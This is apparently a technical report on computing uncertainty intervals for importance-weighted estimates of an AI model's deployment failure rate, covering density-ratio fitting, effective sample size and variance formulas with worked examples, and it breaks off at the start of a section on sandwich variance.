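# Uncertainty intervals for importance-weighted AI evaluation estimates with fitted weights

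## Estimating a deployment failure rate by weighting an evaluation set

An importance-weighted evaluation estimate is a prediction of how often an AI model will fail in real use, computed from a test whose mix of prompts differs from the mix in real use. The evaluator runs the model on an evaluation set, grades each output as a failure or not, and multiplies each result by a weight, which is larger for prompts that are more common in real use than in the test. The estimate has sampling error, so evaluators usually report it with an uncertainty interval. In most applications the weights come from a statistical model fitted to data, but the usual interval treats them as exact constants. That can make the interval too narrow or, less obviously, too wide. This report first covers the case where the evaluator knows the weights, because every later correction starts from its formula.

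Evaluation sets differ from deployment mostly on purpose, because people build them to find failures and so choose prompts likely to produce failures. AdvBench, for example, is a public set of 520 harmful requests and does not resemble ordinary traffic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) counts "distributional validity" among the minimum requirements for any safety inference, meaning that the test inputs must represent the deployment distribution if the result is to predict what happens in deployment. A raw failure rate on a set like AdvBench measures failures only on that set. It may be far above the rate in deployment because the set has so many hard cases, or below it if users send difficult kinds of prompts that the set's builders didn't think of.

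The most direct remedy is to test on deployment prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replaying past user conversations with a candidate model and using the share of replays that show misbehaviour as the forecast for the released model. OpenAI reports that the method improved its estimates of undesired behaviour across several GPT-5-series releases. But the method requires access to the conversations, which OpenAI notes that labs usually cannot share with outside evaluators because they are private. A lab that has them must still grade the responses, and a random sample of traffic contains few risky prompts. With weighting, an evaluator can reuse an already graded evaluation set and needs only the inputs from deployment, or even just a reliable description of their mix.

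### A two-cell example

Suppose an evaluator has n = 10,000 graded prompts, half of them ordinary requests and half risky ones. In deployment, 98% of prompts are ordinary and 2% are risky. The model fails on 0.2% of ordinary prompts and 10% of risky ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the evaluation set contains exactly the expected number of failures, 10 on ordinary prompts and 500 on risky ones, and that the evaluator knows the deployment mix exactly.

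| | Ordinary | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the evaluation set | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of the evaluation set | 50% | 50% |
| Share of deployment | 98% | 2% |
| Failure rate | 0.2% | 10% |
| Failures observed | 10 | 500 |
| Weight | 1.96 | 0.04 |

The raw failure rate is 510 out of 10,000, or 5.1%. The deployment failure rate is

0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.196% + 0.200% = 0.396%.

So the raw rate is almost 13 times too high. Its uncertainty interval doesn't reflect this bias. The standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4.7% to 5.5%. Ten times as many prompts in the same half-and-half mix would only narrow the interval around 5.1%.

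The two cells contribute almost equally to failures in deployment, at 0.196 and 0.200 points, but in the evaluation set risky failures outnumber ordinary ones by fifty to one. This mismatch causes most of the strange behavior of weighted estimates.

### The estimand, covariate shift and the density ratio

Write x for a prompt and Y for its graded outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let p(x) be the frequency of prompt x in the population from which the evaluation set came, and q(x) its frequency in deployment. The model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so let f(x) be the probability that its output on x is a failure. The quantity to be estimated, the estimand, is the failure rate averaged over deployment:

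μ = Σ q(x) f(x), with the sum over all prompts x.

Kaur points out that an observed harm rate doesn't depend on the model alone. It also depends on how the evaluator samples prompts, draws out responses and scores them, and on which threats the evaluation assumes, so changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. The failure rate μ is therefore specific to a particular grader and way of running the model, and a stricter grader defines a different μ.

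The evaluator observes failures on prompts drawn from p and wants an average over q. Weighting connects the two by assuming covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes given an input stays the same (Shimodaira, 2000, cited in Kimura and Hino, 2024, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*). Under this assumption, f(x) is the same function in the test and in use. In the two-cell example, where the evaluator records only each prompt's cell, this means that the risky prompts in the evaluation set are about as hard for the model as the risky prompts that users send. Weighting can do harm when the assumption fails. In the churn-prediction tests of *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), weighting was accurate when the population changed but did worse than the baseline when a faulty data join had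 altered the inputs.

Under covariate shift the right weight is the density ratio,

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

which tells how much more common a prompt is in deployment than in the evaluation set. The reason is a cancellation. Average w(x)Y over prompts drawn from the evaluation population:

E_p[w(x)Y] = Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · f(x) = Σ q(x) f(x) = μ.

The leading p(x) appears because the prompts were drawn from p, and it cancels with the p(x) in the denominator of the weight. The covariate shift assumption allows f(x), observed in the test, to be used as the failure probability in deployment. Kimura and Hino give the same steps for a general loss function, of which a 0-or-1 failure is the simplest case. In the example, the weights are 0.98/0.50 = 1.96 for an ordinary prompt and 0.02/0.50 = 0.04 for a risky one, so one ordinary result counts as much as 49 risky results.

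The cancellation fails if p(x) is zero somewhere that q(x) is not. If 1% of deployment consists of a kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks altogether, there are no examples of it to weight, and the weighted rate describes only the other 99%. The condition that every kind of prompt seen in deployment also has a chance of occurring in the evaluation set is called overlap. Overlap can still be poor in practice when this condition holds. *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias* (Kouw, Krijthe and Loog, 2017) gives an example with bell-shaped source and target distributions, in which every possible input has positive density under both. As the source distribution narrows, the variance of the weights rises, and below a certain width it is infinite.

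Kouw and colleagues also prove that the weights average 1 over the evaluation population. The sum of p(x) · q(x)/p(x) is the sum of q(x), which is 1. In the example, the average is 0.5 × 1.96 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 1. An average weight far from 1 in a real evaluation suggests a problem with the weights or a sample too small for the average to be close to 1.

All of this also applies to models other than language models. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate a prediction model's expected loss in a new population before deployment. Their method handles covariate shift when past decisions have also left some outcomes unrecorded, and they test it on hospital records. For language models, *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) defines "deployment-weighted scores" using the covariate-shift model above, with overlap as a formal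 requirement.

### Two estimators

Replacing the expectation by an average over the n graded prompts gives the unnormalized estimator:

μ̂_U = (1/n) Σ wᵢYᵢ.

In the example it equals (1.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 500) / 10,000 = 39.6 / 10,000 = 0.396%. The self-normalized estimator, which survey statisticians know as the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

μ̂ = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

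Here the weights sum to exactly 10,000, so the unnormalized and self-normalized estimates agree. They differ when the evaluation set contains, by chance, slightly more or fewer heavily weighted prompts than expected. Suppose a model fails on every prompt, and the 10,000 draws include 5,100 ordinary prompts and 4,900 risky ones. The unnormalized estimator then gives a failure rate of 101.9%. The self-normalized estimator gives 100%, as it would for this model with any weights, and its estimates always lie between 0% and 100%.

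A second advantage, more important in practice, is that multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the self-normalized estimate, because the constant cancels from the numerator and denominator. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (Owen, 2025) introduces the estimator for cases where one can compute the two densities only up to unknown constants. Evaluators are often in that position because they have to fit the weights with a classifier or a density model, and the overall scale of the fitted ratio may be wrong.

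The self-normalized estimator has some bias, since the expected value of a ratio is not the ratio of the expected values. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, give the bias as order 1/n. The squared bias then shrinks like 1/n² while the variance shrinks like 1/n, so the bias becomes negligible in large samples, although they warn that it may be far from negligible at low or intermediate sample sizes. In the two-cell example it is about 0.00004 percentage points, less than a thousandth of the standard error. The self-normalized estimator also requires slightly more overlap. Owen notes that the unnormalized version needs evaluation prompts only where failures can occur, whereas the self-normalized version needs them wherever deployment prompts occur, because otherwise the denominator converges to the wrong value. An evaluator rarely knows in advance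 where a model cannot fail, so the unnormalized version's weaker requirement is seldom much help.

Neither estimator has the smaller variance in all cases. When failures are rare, their variances hardly differ. In the example, the standard errors are 0.0625 and 0.0626 points. From here on, μ̂ denotes the self-normalized estimator.

### The fixed-weight variance

The derivation takes a few lines. Subtract μ from μ̂ and put everything over the common denominator:

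μ̂ − μ = Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − μ) / Σ wᵢ.

This is exact. Each term in the numerator has mean zero, because E_p[wY] = μ and E_p[w] = 1, so that E_p[w(Y − μ)] = μ − μ = 0. Divide numerator and denominator by n. The denominator becomes the average weight, which settles at 1 as n grows, and the error of μ̂ then behaves like a plain average of n independent terms wᵢ(Yᵢ − μ). The variance of such an average is the variance of one term over n:

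Var(μ̂) ≈ E_p[w²(Y − μ)²] / n.

Owen (2018) derives the same expression by Taylor expansion (the delta method) in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*. His notation swaps p and q, so p is the target there. He cautions that the formula gives the variance of a linear approximation to μ̂, which may not be close to the variance of μ̂ itself when n is small.

To compute it from data, replace the expectation by the sample average, μ by μ̂, and the limiting value 1 of the denominator by the average weight actually observed. The factors of n cancel and leave

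V̂ = Σ wᵢ²(Yᵢ − μ̂)² / (Σ wᵢ)².

This is the fixed-weight variance, and its square root is the fixed-weight standard error. They are called fixed-weight because the weights wᵢ enter the formula as constants. If the evaluator fitted the weights, a different pair of samples would have produced different weights, and the formula omits this variation.

For the two-cell example the numerator splits into groups:

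- 10 ordinary failures, each contributing 1.96² × (1 − 0.00396)² ≈ 3.81, together 38.1
- 4,990 ordinary prompts without a failure, together 0.30
- 500 risky failures, each contributing 0.04² × (1 − 0.00396)² ≈ 0.0016, together 0.79
- 4,500 risky prompts without a failure, together about 0.0001

The total is 39.2. Dividing by 10,000² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.000626, or about 0.063 percentage points.

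The ten ordinary failures among the ten thousand prompts account for 97% of the variance but only half of the estimate, because the variance depends on the square of each weight. An ordinary failure, which counts 49 times as much as a risky one in the estimate, counts about 2,400 times as much in the variance. A second evaluation with 6 ordinary failures instead of 10 would put the estimated rate near 0.32%, and one with 15 would put it near 0.49%, while a change of 20 or 30 in the number of risky failures would barely affect it.

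Is 0.063 points good or bad? A useful comparison is with a random sample of 10,000 deployment prompts, all graded. Its standard error would be √(μ(1 − μ)/n), which also comes to 0.063 points. In this example, then, weighting costs no precision at all, which is surprising given how lopsided the weights are. The variance formulas in Kouw and colleagues explain it. For a 0-or-1 outcome and the unnormalized estimator, they imply that weighting changes the variance per prompt, relative to direct sampling, by

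μ × (average weight among deployment failures − 1).

About half of the failures in deployment are ordinary prompts with weight 1.96 and half are risky prompts with weight 0.04, so their average weight is 0.99 and weighting barely changes the variance of the estimate. If all the failures had been of a kind that the evaluation set undersampled, the average would have been above 1 and weighting would have increased the variance. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) repeats the common warning that standard importance weighting can be unstable in finite samples. Whether it is unstable for a given evaluation depends on which prompts have large weights and whether the model fails on them.

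### Confidence intervals and coverage

With a large sample the distribution of μ̂ around μ is roughly normal, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

μ̂ ± 1.96 × √V̂.

(The 1.96 is the normal quantile, which happens to equal the weight of an ordinary prompt in the example.) The result is 0.396% ± 0.123 percentage points, or about 0.27% to 0.52%. This is the fixed-weight interval, which evaluators report when they treat fitted weights as known.

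The 95% describes the procedure. If the whole evaluation were repeated many times, with new prompts from the same population, new outputs and new grades, each repetition would produce a new interval. The coverage is the share of these intervals that contain the true μ. If coverage is below the stated level, the interval undercovers, and readers will trust the estimate more than they should. Coverage above the stated level means the interval is wider than necessary. This is the safer error, but it can still cause problems when, for example, a release decision depends on whether the upper end is below some threshold.

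The interval can have the wrong coverage even when the variance formula is correct, because it also requires the estimator to be nearly unbiased, the distribution of μ̂ to be close to normal, and √V̂ to be close to the true standard error in the particular sample. With ten failures contributing 97% of the variance, the last two conditions are doubtful. A sample with few ordinary failures gives both a low μ̂ and a small V̂, so an estimate that is too low comes with an interval that is too short.

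Researchers measure coverage by simulation, where they set the true μ themselves, because μ is unknown in a real evaluation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an example with known weights. It treats 4,961 recorded coding sessions as the entire deployment population, samples from them in a way that doubles the chance of short sessions, and corrects for this with the exact likelihood ratio. The target is an upper bound on the probability of kinds of failure that testing has not yet found. After 3,000 draws, the bound held in 98.0% of runs under the shifted sampling and 97.3% when the sampling matched deployment, against a nominal 95%. Some excess is expected because the bound must remain valid whenever the tester chooses to stop, and such bounds tend to be conservative at any one time. The known shift did not push coverage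 below its nominal level, but there is no such assurance when the weights are fitted.

### Effective sample size, and why it is a poor shortcut

Evaluators who weight their data often report an effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the example, the effective sample size is 10,000² / (5,000 × 1.96² + 5,000 × 0.04²) = 100,000,000 / 19,216, or about 5,200. It equals n when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single prompt has nearly all the weight.

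The formula has a simple justification. Owen gives it in one step: if the outcomes are independent with a common variance σ² and the weights are fixed numbers, the variance of the weighted mean is σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², which is σ²/ESS. The weighted sample is then as good as ESS unweighted observations. That suggests a shortcut. Take the textbook variance of a proportion and put the effective sample size where n would stand:

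μ̂(1 − μ̂) / ESS.

In the example, the shortcut gives a standard error of 0.087 percentage points, compared with 0.063 from the fixed-weight formula. This widens the interval to 0.23%–0.57%, about 39% wider than it should be.

The error comes from assuming that all outcomes have the same variance. Owen qualifies the word "fixed" in his derivation with a note that the outcomes are linked to the weights. An ordinary prompt has outcome variance 0.002 × 0.998 ≈ 0.002, and a risky one has 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is 45 times as much. The risky prompts have weights close to zero, but the shortcut spreads their variance evenly over all the prompts, including those with large weights.

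One can make this exact. A sum weighted by w² over the evaluation population equals a sum weighted by w over deployment, because one factor of w turns p into q. The variance of μ̂, times n, is therefore E_q[w(Y − μ)²]. The shortcut amounts to E_q[w] · E_q[(Y − μ)²], the product of two averages in place of the average of a product. The difference between them is the covariance, across deployment prompts, of the weight and the squared deviation. Elvira and colleagues find the same leftover term when they reconstruct the derivation of the effective sample size, which goes back to a technical report by Kong in 1992. A follow-up paper of 1994 by Kong, Liu and Wong had already conceded that nothing guarantees that the leftover is small. When failures are rare the comparison reduces to a ratio that is easy to remember:

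true variance / shortcut variance ≈ (average weight of deployment failures) / (average weight of all deployment prompts).

In the example this is 0.99 / 1.92, about 0.52. The square root is 0.72, which is also 0.063 divided by 0.087.

The ratio can also exceed 1. Suppose the two mixes are swapped, so that the evaluation set is 98% ordinary and 2% risky and deployment is half and half, with the same failure rates as before. The weights are then 0.51 for an ordinary prompt and 25 for a risky one, the true failure rate is 5.1%, and the effective sample size drops to 784. The shortcut gives a standard error of 0.79 points, but the fixed-weight formula gives 1.08, because nearly all deployment failures now come from the risky prompts, which have the large weights. An interval based on the effective sample size would be about a quarter too narrow. For a safety evaluation, this is worse than an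 interval that is too wide, and it happens naturally when a general-purpose test set contains few of the prompts on which the model fails.

Elvira and colleagues object to the formula on broader grounds. The effective sample size is meant to be the number of direct draws from the target that would give the same precision as the weighted sample, which is defined by a ratio of variances. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) still starts from that definition. The effective sample size defined this way depends on the outcome under study, so the same weights can give a precise estimate for one kind of failure and an imprecise one for another. The formula uses only the weights and gives the same number for both. It also cannot exceed n, although the true value can. By the original definition, the two-cell example has an effective sample size of about 10,060, slightly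 more than the number of prompts tested and nearly double the 5,200 that the formula gives. In Elvira and colleagues' numerical tests with normal distributions, the formula overstated the true value whenever the two means differed, and by more the further apart they were. When the spreads differed, the formula was sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a useful estimate either. If the evaluation set matches deployment exactly, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is n, however rare the failure. But the relative error, which is the standard error divided by μ, grows without limit as failures become rarer. Owen's slides give a rule of thumb that plain sampling needs about 100/μ observations for a relative error of 10%. At a failure rate of 0.396%, that is about 25,000 deployment prompts.

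A simulation in the same slides shows how inaccurate the shortcut can be. It models a software project with ten tasks of random length and estimates the probability that the project takes more than 70 days. Owen deliberately oversamples long durations and weights them down to compensate, much as an evaluator does with risky prompts. With 200,000 runs, he estimates the probability at 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of 0.036 in 100,000. The weighting cut the variance by a factor of about 1,200 compared with plain sampling, even though the effective sample size was only 7,470. A standard error computed by the shortcut would have been about 180 times too large.

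The effective sample size is still useful as a warning. In Owen's first attempt at the same problem, which used 10,000 runs and a cruder way of lengthening the durations, it was 4.9, and a single run held 43% of the total weight. An estimate with weights this concentrated deserves little trust. The formula doesn't need outcomes, so an evaluator can run this check before paying for any grading. After grading, the shortcut saves little work, because computing the sum of wᵢ²(Yᵢ − μ̂)² takes only one more column in the same spreadsheet.

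## Fitting the weights from a classifier or a density model

In the two-cell example, the evaluator knew the deployment mix. More often, the evaluator has only a sample of m ungraded deployment prompts and must estimate the density ratio q(x)/p(x) by comparing them with the n evaluation prompts. This step doesn't use the grades, so the evaluator can do it before running the model.

### The classifier route

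The usual method treats the comparison as a classification problem:

1. Pool the two samples and label each prompt by its origin, 1 for deployment and 0 for evaluation.
2. Train a classifier that outputs a probability, such as logistic regression, to predict the label from the prompt. Call its output π(x).
3. Give each evaluation prompt the weight (n/m) · π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. A share m/(n + m) of the pool comes from deployment and the rest from the evaluation set, so among pooled prompts of kind x the expected proportion from deployment is

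π(x) = m q(x) / [m q(x) + n p(x)].

The proportion from the evaluation set, 1 − π(x), has the same denominator with n p(x) on top. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds,

π(x) / (1 − π(x)) = (m/n) · q(x)/p(x),

and multiplying by n/m leaves the density ratio. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, in *Density Ratio Estimation*, a review of the field, give this derivation and apply it to logistic regression, which makes the log-odds a linear function of the features. The weight is then (n/m) · exp(θ·ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is the list of features and θ the fitted coefficients.

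Suppose the deployment sample in the two-cell example has 2,000 prompts, 1,960 of them ordinary and 40 risky. The pool then holds 6,960 ordinary prompts, of which 28.2% come from deployment. The odds that an ordinary prompt comes from deployment are 1,960/5,000 = 0.392, and multiplying by n/m = 5 gives the same weight as before, 1.96. For risky prompts the odds are 40/5,000 = 0.008 and the weight is 0.04.

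Every weight contains the same factor n/m, which cancels in the self-normalized estimate μ̂. Many people train on equal numbers from each class, which multiplies the ideal odds by a constant and so doesn't change μ̂ either. The unnormalized estimate does depend on n/m, and omitting it here would give 0.079% instead of 0.396%. The factor is worth computing for either estimator, because the evaluator needs it to check whether the average weight is near 1.

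### Calibration

A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its weights are correct. The weights in this example are exact because π(x) is the correct probability. But π(x) never exceeds 0.282, so with a cutoff of one half the classifier labels every prompt an evaluation prompt. It is right 83% of the time, which anyone could match without reading the prompts.

A miscalibrated classifier, whose probabilities don't match the actual proportions, gives biased weights even if it ranks the prompts perfectly. An ordinary prompt should have 49 times the weight of a risky one. If the analyst penalizes large coefficients so heavily that the difference in log-odds between the two cells shrinks by half, the ratio falls from 49 to its square root, 7, and the estimated failure rate becomes 0.875 × 0.2% + 0.125 × 10% = 1.4%, more than three times too high. An overconfident classifier that increases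 the difference by half produces a ratio of 343 and an estimate of 0.23%. The ranking of the prompts is the same in all three cases. Errors matter most when π(x) is close to 1, since the odds at 0.995 are twice the odds at 0.99.

Calibration alone isn't enough either. A classifier that outputs m/(n + m) for every prompt is perfectly calibrated over the pool, but it gives every prompt the same weight, so the weighted estimate is just the raw rate of 5.1%. It is more useful to check balance, which means that the features have the same averages in the weighted evaluation set as in the deployment sample. With the overpenalized classifier, risky prompts would make up 12.5% of the weighted evaluation set but only 2% of the deployment sample, and the analyst would see the problem immediately. Balance can be checked only for recorded features.

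### Separate density models and direct ratio fitting

The evaluator can fit a density model to each sample instead of training a classifier, then divide one density by the other. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) does this to predict a language model's score on a new benchmark from its results on an old one. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that can estimate how probable a given prompt is, on each benchmark and derives the weights from the ratio of the two probabilities.

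The standard objection to using a density model is that dividing by an estimated density magnifies its error. If the evaluation density at some prompt is 0.002 and the model estimates 0.001, the weight doubles, although the estimate is off by only 0.001. Direct methods avoid this by fitting the ratio itself.

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, introduced the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP. If ŵ(x) is a good ratio, then ŵ(x)p(x) should reproduce the deployment density q(x). KLIEP minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to this product,

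E_q[log(q/p)] − E_q[log ŵ].

The first term doesn't depend on the fit, so the task is to

maximize (1/m) Σⱼ log ŵ(xⱼ) over the deployment prompts,

subject to (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) = 1 over the evaluation prompts and ŵ ≥ 0.

In the original version of KLIEP, ŵ is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centered on deployment points, because the ratio tends to be large where deployment prompts are dense. Cross-validation on the deployment sample sets the width of the bumps, which suits an evaluator with few graded prompts but plenty of ungraded traffic. The constraint forces the weights to average exactly 1 on the prompts used in the fit, so KLIEP weights pass a check of that average even when the fit is poor.

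*Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) contrasts KLIEP with least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), which uses squared error in place of the divergence. It minimizes ½E_p[(ŵ − w)²]. This seems to require the unknown w, but when one multiplies out the square, w appears only in a constant and in the cross term E_p[ŵw], which equals E_q[ŵ] by the same cancellation as before. So the evaluator can minimize

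(1/2n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ)² − (1/m) Σⱼ ŵ(xⱼ),

with the first sum over evaluation prompts and the second over deployment prompts. If ŵ is linear in its parameters and there are no constraints, the solution takes one system of linear equations. But some weights can then come out negative. Gonzalez Poses and Volker, in *Covariate shift adjustment*, a tutorial for an R package, met this problem with insurance records, where they fitted a cost model on southern US regions and tested it on northern ones. They raised the offending weights to 0.01. Reweighting increased the share of variance explained in the north from 67% to 70%, a modest gain.

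Kernel mean matching, an older related method, optimizes for balance by searching for weights that make the features' averages agree in the two samples. Sugiyama and colleagues write in their review that its weakness is the lack of a reliable way to choose the kernel width.

When x is a cell label and every cell has its own free weight, all of these methods set each cell's weight to its share of the deployment sample divided by its share of the evaluation set. They differ when there are too many combinations of features to give each its own weight, so the fit has to assume some shape for the ratio.

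### Which method is most efficient

The best way to fit the weights depends on whether the assumed shape of the densities is correct. *Theoretical Analysis of Density Ratio Estimation* (Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama, 2010) compares logistic regression, KLIEP and fitting the two densities separately. It proves that if both densities belong to a known exponential family (a class that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions), fitting them separately is best, followed by logistic regression and then KLIEP. If they don't, KLIEP is better than both other methods.

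The first result is compatible with both the advice against dividing two densities and an earlier theorem in Qin's *Inferences for case-control and semiparametric two-sample density ratio models* (1998). According to the review by Sugiyama and colleagues, Qin showed that a correctly specified logistic regression has the smallest large-sample variance in a class of semiparametric estimators, which assume a form for the ratio but nothing about either density. Someone who knows the form of both densities has more information and can do better. For prompts, hardly anyone could defend a parametric form for either density, so evaluators are in the case where KLIEP did best.

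More recent theory is more favorable to density models. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, prove that separately fitted densities are good enough if the density ratio rarely exceeds some bound B. To estimate a deployment average to within about ε, the analyst discards prompts whose fitted ratio is above B and needs a total-variation error of at most ε for the deployment density and ε/B for the evaluation density, which is the denominator of the ratio. These are absolute errors, so they are demanding when failures are rare. For a failure rate near 0.4%, ε would have to be perhaps 0.1%, and with B = 20 the evaluation density would need to be accurate to 0.005%. Adil and Błasiok also give what they describe as the first guarantee for logistic-regression weights, again for exponential families. The number of prompts it shows to be sufficient grows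 as 1/ε⁸, which is 10²⁴ at ε = 0.1%. Logistic regression surely needs far fewer than this upper bound, but the bound is too large to be of practical use for rare failures.

### What x is when the input is a prompt

So far x has stood for a prompt, but long prompts almost never repeat word for word, so nobody can estimate how common a particular one is. The evaluator has to use a description of the prompt as x instead, and the choice of description often matters more than the choice of fitting method.

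Topic labels are the simplest description. With a few dozen topics, the weights are ratios of topic shares, and anyone can inspect them. Embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent a text, keep much more information but have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* defines its covariate-shift model on a "profile" of the prompt, and the weights depend only on that profile.

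In *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021), users wrote short yes-or-no functions, called slices, for the ways they expected the data to differ. For a classifier of positive and negative reviews, one slice might check for the word "not". A version of KLIEP adapted to noisy slices then fitted the weights to these answers instead of the raw text. In tests on language and image classifiers, the error of the estimated accuracy was up to three times smaller than with standard weighting when the slices captured the whole shift, and up to two times smaller when the slices were noisy and incomplete. This work predates today's chat systems, and its tasks had fixed labels and error rates much higher than a deployed assistant's failure rate, so the size of the gain may not carry over. Its division of features into four groups is still useful: (1) features that differ between the samples, affect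 the outcome and are recorded by the user, (2) features that differ and affect the outcome but that the user has missed, (3) features that differ but don't affect the outcome, and (4) features that don't differ.

Leaving out a relevant feature biases the estimate. In the two-cell example, risky prompts fail 10% of the time in the evaluation set. Suppose half of them use a jailbreak, a wording designed to get around the model's refusals, and fail 19% of the time, while the other half fail 1% of the time. In deployment, only 5% of risky prompts use a jailbreak, so the failure rate for risky prompts is 0.05 × 19% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.9%, and the overall rate is 0.234%. Weights that depend only on the ordinary/risky label still give 0.396%, with a 95% interval of 0.27% to 0.52%, which excludes the true rate. If the evaluator adds a jailbreak label, the weights become 0.004 for risky prompts with a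 jailbreak and 0.076 for those without, and the bias disappears.

Adding irrelevant features to x can ruin the weights. Chen and colleagues give an example with two features, where the outcome depends only on the first. The second lies between 0 and 1 in the source sample and between −1 and 0 in the target, so the true ratio is zero at every source point and the unnormalized estimate is zero whatever the outcomes were. Weighting on the first feature alone solves the problem. Gonzalez Poses and Volker dropped the region variable from the insurance data before fitting. It would have shown which sample each record came from.

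Prompts contain many such giveaways. Evaluation prompts may end with the same instruction, lack typing errors, or come from one author with a recognizable style. A strong classifier working on embeddings will use these differences to separate the samples almost perfectly. Suppose it assigns π = 0.0001 to 9,990 of the 10,000 evaluation prompts and π = 0.5 to the other ten, which happen to look like real traffic. The odds are 0.0001 and 1, so ten prompts hold 91% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 12. If the model fails on none of the ten, the estimate is close to zero, and if it fails on one, the estimate is about 9%. Self-normalization hides the problem because it rescales the weights to average 1. Before rescaling, their average is 5 × 11/10,000 = 0.0055.

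In logistic regression, perfect separation makes the coefficients grow without limit, so no finite solution exists and the penalty or the stopping rule determines the weights. Direct fitting can also fail, and *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (2025) studies when a direct estimate exists. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) lists methods for bridging the "density chasm" between distant samples, such as training classifiers on a series of intermediate distributions. These methods can improve the estimate of a very large or very small ratio, but they can't supply graded outcomes for kinds of prompts that the evaluation set lacks. An evaluator who finds near-perfect separation should therefore first check which features cause it. If those features are unrelated to failure, removing them restores the overlap; otherwise, the evaluation set needs different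 prompts.

### Sampling noise and misspecification

Fitted weights contain two kinds of error, and an interval can account for only the first, which is sampling noise. Of 2,000 deployment prompts in the two-cell example, 40 should be risky, but chance alone will often produce anything from 28 to 52. Over that range, the same graded outcomes give estimated failure rates from 0.34% to 0.45%. This variation shrinks as m grows. The fixed-weight interval omits it, but the sandwich variance derived in the next section can include it.

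The second is misspecification, where the assumed features or shape of the ratio are wrong. More data doesn't fix this. Sugiyama and colleagues prove that with a fixed set of basis functions, KLIEP estimates converge at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size and are approximately normal around the best ratio those functions can express, which may not be the true ratio. An interval built on this theory can therefore have exactly its nominal coverage for a value other than the true one.

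In the jailbreak example, the estimate is too high by 0.162 points, which is 2.6 standard errors with 10,000 evaluation prompts and about 8 with 100,000. A larger evaluation therefore makes the interval less likely to contain the true value. Refitting with other features or another method is a partial check. If the estimates differ by more than noise can explain, at least one of the fits is misspecified. Agreement is weaker evidence that the fits are correct, because two methods that use the same features will miss the same jailbreaks.

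### When errors in the ratio matter

A poor estimate of the ratio doesn't always mean a poor estimate of the failure rate. Scale the fitted weights to average 1 over the evaluation population, as the true ones do. The bias that they cause is

E_p[ŵf] − E_p[wf] = E_p[(ŵ − w) f] = Cov_p(ŵ − w, f),

the covariance between the error of the weight and the failure probability. The last step holds because ŵ − w averages zero. Weights that are badly wrong about the language of a prompt do no harm if the model fails equally often in every language. A small error does harm if it falls on the prompts that fail.

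*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves a similar result for conformal prediction, a method that puts a set around each prediction so that the set contains the true outcome with a stated probability. Only the part of the weight error that is related to the prediction error can shift the coverage. In a simulation published in September 2026, the inputs had five dimensions, the shift affected only one of them, and the target coverage was 90%. With 1,000 inputs from each population, a kernel estimate of the ratio had an average absolute error (L1 error) of 0.69, which is large for weights that average 1. Correcting the overall scale of the weights reduced this error to about 0.38. Yet the resulting shift in coverage was at most 0.003, because most of the error lay in directions that hardly affected the outcome. Logistic regression,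 which had the correct form here, had L1 errors of 0.04 to 0.12 and shifted coverage by 0.002 to 0.005. Its much more accurate ratio therefore brought no visible improvement in coverage, though shifts this small are near the limit of what the simulation can detect.

The kernel estimate did fail in another way, because its largest weight was about 36, while the true maximum was 4.07. Pournaderi's guarantee adds a safety margin that grows with the largest weight. Here the margin exceeded the entire 10% error allowance, so the guarantee held only for a set containing every possible outcome. Clipping, covered later, limits such weights but introduces some bias.

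A shift of 0.003 is also small only relative to the 10% that Pournaderi was estimating. If the deployment failure rate were 0.396%, an error of 0.3 percentage points would be about three quarters of the rate. The evaluator usually can't tell in advance whether the errors in the weights fall on the prompts that fail, because this depends on the failure probabilities f(x), which the evaluation is supposed to estimate.

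## The sandwich variance with fitted weights

Once the outputs are graded, the evaluator can compute how much a small change in the weights would move the estimated failure rate. The sandwich variance combines this sensitivity with the sampling error of the classifier that produced the weights. The method comes from the theory of M-estimators, which solve an equation that sets a sum over the data to zero. *The Calculus of M-Estimation* (Stefanski and Boos, 2001) gives a general recipe, which this section applies to weights from logistic regression.

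### Two equations solved together

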